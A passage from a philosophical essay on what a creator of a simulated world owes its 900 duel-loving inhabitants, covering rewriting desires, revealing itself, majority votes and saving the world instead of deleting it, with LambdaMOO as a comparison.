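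Those who believe in a duty to protect might reject the verdict on pain because they want the creator to remove needless suffering without being asked. They are probably right about the dogs, which can't choose a setting, but the creator should still leave them enough pain to warn them away from fires.

Rewriting desires is hardest to condemn on the view that what is good for the inhabitants depends on the inhabitants themselves. If the creator made the 900 love peace, peace might really be good for them. But as with any designed agreement, the creator cannot count approval it has installed, so it has to ask people before changing them.

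Suppose a creator has already rewritten the 900, regrets it and wants to restore their old love of duelling. The peaceful people who now exist would be horrified, and by the same rule their refusal should count, so undoing the wrong would mean rewriting 900 people against their will a second time. Even with perfect records of their old desires, the creator could acceptably restore only those who read about their former selves and asked to change back. This is a strong reason not to rewrite anyone who hasn't asked for it, even as an experiment.

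Speaking openly to the inhabitants also fails the test of reversibility, because once they know they have a creator, it cannot make them forget without tampering with their minds. Some supporters of leaving them alone would object for that reason, and also because the inhabitants cannot debate duelling as equals with someone who controls the weather. Mill's principle allows persuasion, but he had in mind neighbours, who hold no such power over each other. The creator could reduce the pressure by leaving a clear account of their world in a library, where people could read it, argue about it or ignore it, instead of appearing in the sky. It could also promise not to punish anyone who disagreed, although LambdaMOO's players might advise the inhabitants to get that promise in writing.

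Of the five main views, only the claim that a maker owns what it makes gives the creator much support for ending the simulation. A vote would not make ending it acceptable. If LambdaMOO's shutdown ballot had passed, the players who opposed it would have lost a place they loved. In the duelling world, a simple majority vote to end the simulation would let 501 people have the other 499 killed.

A creator that can no longer afford the electricity has better options than deleting the world. It could look for a new owner who accepts the same court. It could also run the world at a tenth of its usual speed, which would need roughly a tenth of the computing power. The inhabitants would notice no difference, because their thoughts would slow down too. As a last resort, it could save the world and stop the machine. If someone later restarted the world from the exact saved state, the inhabitants would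 continue where they left off. If nobody did, they would lose as much as if they had been deleted, so the creator should arrange who will restart the world, and who will pay, before stopping the machine.
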